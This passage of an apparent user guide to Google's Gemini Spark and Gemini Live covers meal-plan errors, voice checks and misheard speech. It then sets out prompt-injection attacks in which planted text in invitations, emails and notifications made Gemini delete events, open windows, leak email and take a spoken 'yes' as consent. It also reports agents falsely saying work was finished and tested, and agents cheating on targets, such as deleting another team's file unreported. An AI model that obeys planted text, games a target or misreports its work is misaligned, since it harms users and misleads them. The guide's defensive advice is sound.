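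When merging ingredients, Spark might list chickpeas and garbanzo beans separately, although they are the same thing, or count spring onions as ordinary onions. The family would end up with too much of one ingredient or none of another.

Allergies matter most in a meal plan. A noodle recipe might call for "satay sauce" without mentioning peanuts. Spark may know about an allergy from an earlier chat, but it isn't safe to rely on that. Ingredients can also conflict with a diet in ways that are easy to miss. For example, some feta contains animal rennet, which many vegetarians avoid.

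The user can prevent many of these mistakes with a precise request at the start:

> Start a task. Every Friday at 5 p.m., plan three vegetarian dinners for four people. Use only the Doc called "Family dinners", and don't change it. Each portion needs at least 20 grams of protein, counting dried or drained weights. One of us is allergic to peanuts, so leave out anything that may contain them and tell me if you're unsure. Show the original servings and the sums for each recipe. Then make one grocery list as a new note in Keep, with every ingredient listed once.

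This is a lot to say without stumbling, so the user can dictate it in parts, then open the schedule and read the instructions Spark has saved. If those instructions don't mention the peanut allergy, Spark may avoid peanuts in the first week but include them in the third.

It might also help to ask for the calculations in a spreadsheet. A formula that multiplies each amount by the number of people and divides it by the recipe's servings is easy to check and works the same way every week. The user still has to confirm the servings, because the amounts will be wrong if someone enters four instead of six.

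Spark can also order the food through Instacart, a grocery delivery service, if the user connects it. Users can set a spending cap, and Spark should ask before paying, according to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026). Users may want to check the list before approving the payment, since a spending cap won't stop Spark from buying the wrong items.

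### Why small mistakes add up

The meal plan takes about ten steps. Spark has to find the file, choose the recipes, read the servings, scale the amounts, convert units, calculate protein, check for allergens, merge the ingredients, write the plan and write the grocery list.

Suppose a meal plan takes ten steps, and each has a 95% chance of going right regardless of the others. The chance that all ten go right is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so about four in ten plans would contain at least one mistake. If each step were 99% reliable, about one in ten plans would.

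The 95% is only an illustration, as Google hasn't published a figure for Spark. Steps also affect each other. For example, one badly formatted recipe file can cause mistakes at several steps. If mistakes tend to occur together like this, more than 60% of plans will be free of mistakes even if each step is right 95% of the time, but the plans that fail may have several problems at once.

An agent can also notice a mistake and fix it. Spark might notice that 200 grams of lentils is very little for four people, or that the bake is short of protein. If it corrected half of its mistakes, each step would be 97.5% reliable and about 78% of plans would be right. The user can encourage these corrections by asking Spark to compare the finished list with the recipes.

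However, the agent can repair a mistake only if it detects it. *Gemini 3.5 -3.8 flash review on real ML and DS jobs*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes one user's test of Gemini 3.8 Flash on a software project in Antigravity. The agent repeatedly reported that the work was finished and tested, although the application could no longer start. This is one person's experience with programming rather than with Spark, but Google also used Antigravity to launch Spark. It is therefore worth checking the meal plan, including the lentils, even after Spark reports that it is ready.

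The calculation also gives every mistake the same weight. An extra onion makes a plan "wrong" but hardly matters, while a missed peanut could put someone in hospital. Spending two minutes checking for allergens makes more sense than checking every line equally carefully.

### What reviewers have found

Nobody appears to have published a systematic test of Spark's outlines or meal plans. Peters (2026), in *Gemini’s new AI agent is about as good as Google’s demo*, tried Spark for The Verge and found that it could be "shockingly good" at doing things for the user, but doubted that it was worth the money and the possible loss of privacy. Spark is now free in most countries, so price is less of a concern, but the privacy concern remains.

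Woodward (2026), in *Put Gemini to work for you*, described how Gemini went through old statements to explain a $389 electricity bill. Its explanation was that the family's heat pump was switching on at around 4 p.m., when power was expensive. This job resembles the meal plan because Gemini had to draw a conclusion from figures in several documents. The example is encouraging, but Woodward runs the Gemini app at Google and chose which jobs to describe.

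Woodward also admitted that testing hadn't eliminated all of Spark's mistakes. Rijo noted another limitation, that Spark sometimes leaves the final click to the user. For a grocery order, that pause gives the user a useful last chance to read the list before paying.

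## Checking the results and guarding against planted instructions

Gmail Live shows a transcript and links to the emails it used, so people can check an answer by looking at the phone. But many people choose voice because they can't look at it, for example while cooking or driving. They have to trust the spoken answer or check it later.

You can do a few checks by voice. Asking "Who sent that, and when?" takes seconds and could reveal that the answer came from an old email, such as last year's permission slip or a parcel update from three months ago. It is less likely to reveal a detail the model invented, because the same model answers both questions. Asking "Are you sure?" is even less useful, because the model may repeat a wrong answer just as confidently.

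On screen, the transcript shows whether Gemini misheard the question, and the source email shows whether the answer is right. Neither shows whether Gemini carried out a command, such as archiving a message, so the user has to check that in Gmail.

### How much to check

A check is worth making when the chance of a mistake, multiplied by the time the mistake would waste, exceeds the time the check takes. Suppose that one in 50 spoken answers is wrong and that opening the source email takes 15 seconds. If a mistake would waste five minutes on a walk, the average loss is 6 seconds per question, so the check isn't worth making. It is worth making if a mistake would mean missing a clinic appointment and losing four hours, because the average loss is then almost five minutes. The one-in-50 rate is invented, but the time lost to a mistake varies so much between tasks that the exact error rate often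 doesn't matter.

| Result | What a mistake could cost | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Gate number | A walk across the terminal | The departure board |
| Starred or archived message | A short search | The message itself, later that day |
| Appointment time | A missed appointment | The source email and its date |
| Document for colleagues | A wrong price or name that others rely on | Every figure and name, before sharing |
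| Deleted message | Permanent loss, probably after 30 days | The list of messages beforehand, and Trash the same day |
| Sent email or invitation | Other people act on it, or the wrong person reads it | Recipients, date, time and text, before approving |

The departure board is a better check on the gate number than the source email because the airline may have changed the gate since sending the email. In that case, the email would only confirm that Gemini read out the old gate correctly.

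Invitations need the most care because the user can't fully undo them once they are sent. If Spark invites eight people for Tuesday instead of Thursday, a correction may arrive after someone has booked a babysitter. It is best to approve invitations while looking at the screen, even after doing the rest of the job by voice.

Someone who can't look at their phone can ask Gemini Live to star the email, then read it themselves later. This works if the email is about a form due tomorrow, but not if it's about a train that leaves in ten minutes.

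### Using voice while driving

Talking to an assistant takes up a driver's attention even if their eyes stay on the road. Strayer and colleagues (2017), in *The Smartphone and the Driver's Cognitive Workload*, had people drive on suburban roads while using Siri, Google Now or Microsoft's Cortana to make calls, choose music and send texts. The drivers' mental workload was much higher than when they only drove, and similar to their workload during a demanding test of memory and arithmetic. It stayed high for some time after they finished using the assistant.

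Google's assistant was the least demanding of the three. The differences were linked to how many errors each system made and how long it took to complete an action. Today's assistants are faster and understand speech better, so they may be less demanding. But sorting email also requires decisions, such as whether a message from school can wait, and better speech recognition doesn't make those easier.

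It is safest to leave email until the car is parked, especially if the task involves deleting, sending or approving something, because the driver can't safely check the screen.

### Misheard names, accents and other people's voices

Researchers often measure speech recognition by its word error rate. This is the number of words the software replaces, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the person said. The measure treats every word as equally important.

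"Archive everything from Dana except the email about the lease" has ten words, so getting any one of them wrong gives an error rate of 10%. If the software transcribes "the email" as "an email", the command still works. If it transcribes "Dana" as "Dan", Gemini would archive another person's messages. If it omits "except", Gemini could archive the lease email too.

Names are a particular problem because many sound alike or have several spellings. A user with contacts called Sean and Shaun can give a surname or an email address, or ask Gemini to read out the sender's full name before it acts.

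Noise and accents also make mistakes more likely. Voice agents completed fewer τ-Voice tasks with background noise and varied accents than in clean audio, but that comparison doesn't show how much an accent matters in a quiet room.

Koenecke and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from five companies, including Google, on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Speech recognition has improved since then, but a system with a good average score can still work poorly for some people. Users can check how well it recognizes their own speech by reading out the names of the 20 people they email most and counting how many appear correctly in the transcript.

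*Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), a study of Gemini's voice assistant by the security company SafeBreach, points out that Gemini automatically opens the microphone after asking a question. It might then mistake someone else's speech for the user's answer, such as a child's "yes" to a sibling just after Gemini has asked whether to delete three messages. It is safer to end the conversation with Gemini before talking to someone else.

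### How a stranger's email can become a command

Even if Gemini recognises every word correctly, it can follow instructions from someone other than the user. When a user asks for a summary of new emails, the model receives both the request and the text of the emails. Because both reach the model as language, it can mistake text it should only summarise for an instruction to follow. An attacker can exploit this by putting instructions for the assistant in an email, which is known as prompt injection.

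The possible damage depends on what the assistant can do. If it can only read email, planted text could still make it give a false answer. IT Brew's *In summary* (2025) reported in July that a researcher had hidden a command in an email that made Gemini add a fake security alert to its summary. A user who only heard the summary might believe the warning came from Google.

An assistant that can also delete messages, create events or open websites might act on the planted text. Gemini Live and Spark therefore carry more risk than Gmail Live.

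### The attacks in "Invitation Is All You Need"

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) examined what such attacks could do to users of Gemini's web app, its mobile app and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant. They tested the attacks on their own accounts by planting text in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. They assumed the attacker knew the victim's email address but had no special expertise in AI.

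The victim only had to ask an ordinary question, such as what was on their calendar that week. Gemini then read the planted text along with the real events. In some tests, Gemini acted only after the victim thanked it, so they would have had little reason to connect the action with an invitation.

The study covered 14 attack scenarios. In the tests, Gemini deleted a calendar event, turned on a boiler, opened windows through a smart home system and started a Zoom video stream. Another attack sent information from the user's emails to an outside website. A few scenarios went beyond the new tests, including one in which an attack might spread from one person's contacts to the next, based on what the researchers had already shown Gemini could do.

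They rated each attack by its likely harm and by how easy it would be to carry out. The harm rating was the highest of four scores, for money, daily life, safety and privacy. Leaking emails was rated a critical risk, while deleting a calendar event was a medium one because the user could easily restore it.

Nassi and colleagues concluded that 73% of the threats posed a high to critical risk, although their listed ratings give 10 of 14, or 71%. Most attacks got the top likelihood rating because they needed only a laptop, the victim's address and less than a day of preparation. The rating didn't measure how often Gemini obeyed the planted text, so the 73% figure doesn't show how many attacks succeed.

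They estimated that a combination of defences would reduce the risks to between very low and medium. To get this estimate, they rescored the attacks, assuming the defences would make them much harder to carry out.

### Google's defences and later attacks

The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Google called the techniques "theoretical" but said it had sped up its work on defences, including more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection of planted instructions.

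In June 2025, Google listed five layers of defence on top of training Gemini with examples of attacks:

- Classifiers look for malicious instructions in the material Gemini reads.
- Extra instructions remind the model to do what the user asked and ignore commands in that material.
- Filters remove suspicious links and formatting that could load outside content.
- Gemini asks the user to confirm certain actions.
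- Notifications tell users when Google has blocked a threat.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind continuously tests Gemini with attacks that adapt to its defences. A filter that blocks every known attack may still fail when an attacker rewrites the message to get past it, which is why Google uses several layers of defence.

SafeBreach found a similar weakness in Gemini's voice assistant. Its researchers first tried the earlier trick of planting an instruction that would take effect when the user next said "yes" or "thanks", but Gemini blocked it every time. They then got around the new defence using text in phone notifications, which could come from WhatsApp, Slack or a text message.

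In the new attack, the user heard a harmless question while the written conversation contained a request for permission to do something else. When the user said "yes" to the question, Gemini treated it as consent to the hidden request. The researchers used this to open windows, start a video call, change what Gemini remembered about the user and create a recurring task.

This attack worked best on people who weren't looking at the screen, such as drivers. A confirmation prompt protects users only if they know what they are agreeing to. SafeBreach reported the attack in August 2025, and Google confirmed in November that improved classifiers had blocked it.

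Google has also fixed other weaknesses in Gemini. SiliconANGLE's *‘Gemini Trifecta’ vulnerabilities in Google AI highlight risks of indirect prompt injection* (2025) covered three that the security company Tenable found, including one in Gemini's browsing tool. In January, SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reported that another company, Miggo, had used a calendar invitation to access private meeting details.

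These fixes stopped particular attacks, but new ones may still work. Gavish (2026) wrote in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection isn't the kind of technical problem "you 'solve' and move on". Google now generates variations of known attacks and runs them against apps such as Gmail and Docs, with and without each new defence. Gavish said the attacks had become less successful but didn't say how many still worked.

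Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported that Google's latest Gemini models were among the strongest against prompt injection in independent tests by Gray Swan, an AI security company. This is somewhat reassuring, but the tests compared models, and the risk of an attack on Gemini Live also depends on which apps it can reach and when it asks for permission.

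SafeBreach carried out its attacks about a year before Gemini Live could delete emails or start Spark jobs. No one appears to have published tests of attacks on those newer features.

### What users can do about planted instructions

Nassi and colleagues advise users to give an assistant as few permissions as possible. Someone who only asks Gemini Live about email doesn't need to connect their smart home. "Allow once" is safer than "Always allow" when a conversation includes messages from strangers.

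A setting in Google Calendar lets users choose whether it automatically adds invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they have responded by email. The stricter choices make it harder for a stranger to put text where Gemini will read it. They don't help if the attacker is a colleague or has taken over a friend's account. Google warns that the "known senders" option may reveal to people that they aren't in the user's contacts.

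If Gemini reads out a security warning or an unexpected request for money, the user should open the original message and contact the supposed sender another way. This also applies to messages that seem to come from a manager or relative, because SafeBreach made Gemini attribute invented messages to real contacts. If Gemini suddenly asks a question in another language, or unexpectedly asks "Are you still there?", the user has good reason to look at the screen before saying "yes".

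Spark jobs that start when an email arrives need particular care. If the user sets one to run for any message about an invoice, a stranger can start it by sending a fake invoice. Limiting the job to named senders reduces this risk. It also helps if Spark only prepares a list for review and the user handles any payments or replies.

After a suspicious conversation, it makes sense to check Gemini's memory summary and scheduled tasks as well as the inbox. Deleting the suspicious email doesn't cancel a recurring task that its text may have created.

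### When an agent takes shortcuts

An agent can also do the wrong thing without any attacker. If a user asks Spark to clear their unread messages, it could bring the unread count to zero by marking them all as read, without telling the user about any of them. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means meeting the stated target in a way that defeats its purpose.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat in this way while doing ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios, and each model tries every version of a scenario five times. In one scenario, the agent must free up space in storage shared by several teams. According to Faisal, one agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

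The free version of Spark reportedly runs on Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which cheated in 18.6% of runs. The lowest rate was 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

It is less clear which model subscribers use. 9to5Google's *Gemini app gets 3.7 Flash* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.7 Flash began powering Spark in August. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash in September, and its *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app* (2026) announced another model for Pro and Ultra subscribers in October. The model could matter because Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, the worst result in the test, while Google's Gemini 4 models did so in 8.0 to 19.5%.

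Hydrogen's score of almost one in five doesn't show how often Spark will cheat on everyday jobs such as grocery lists. Gray Swan tested the model without Spark's own instructions and approval requests, and its scenarios may offer more tempting shortcuts than most household jobs. The scores are also uncertain because there were only 25 scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with an uncertainty range of 1.2 to 7.8%.

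The test is most relevant to jobs with an easily measured target, such as "free up 5 GB in my Drive". Spark can delete files there, so it could reach the target by deleting the only copy of a family video. In a meal plan, it could meet a protein target by counting three portions instead of four without saying so.

In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reported the concern that a model that cheats on minor tasks may also cheat when more is at stake. Faisal noted Anthropic's August finding that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

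To make shortcuts less likely, users can say what Spark must leave alone and ask for a list of proposed changes first.
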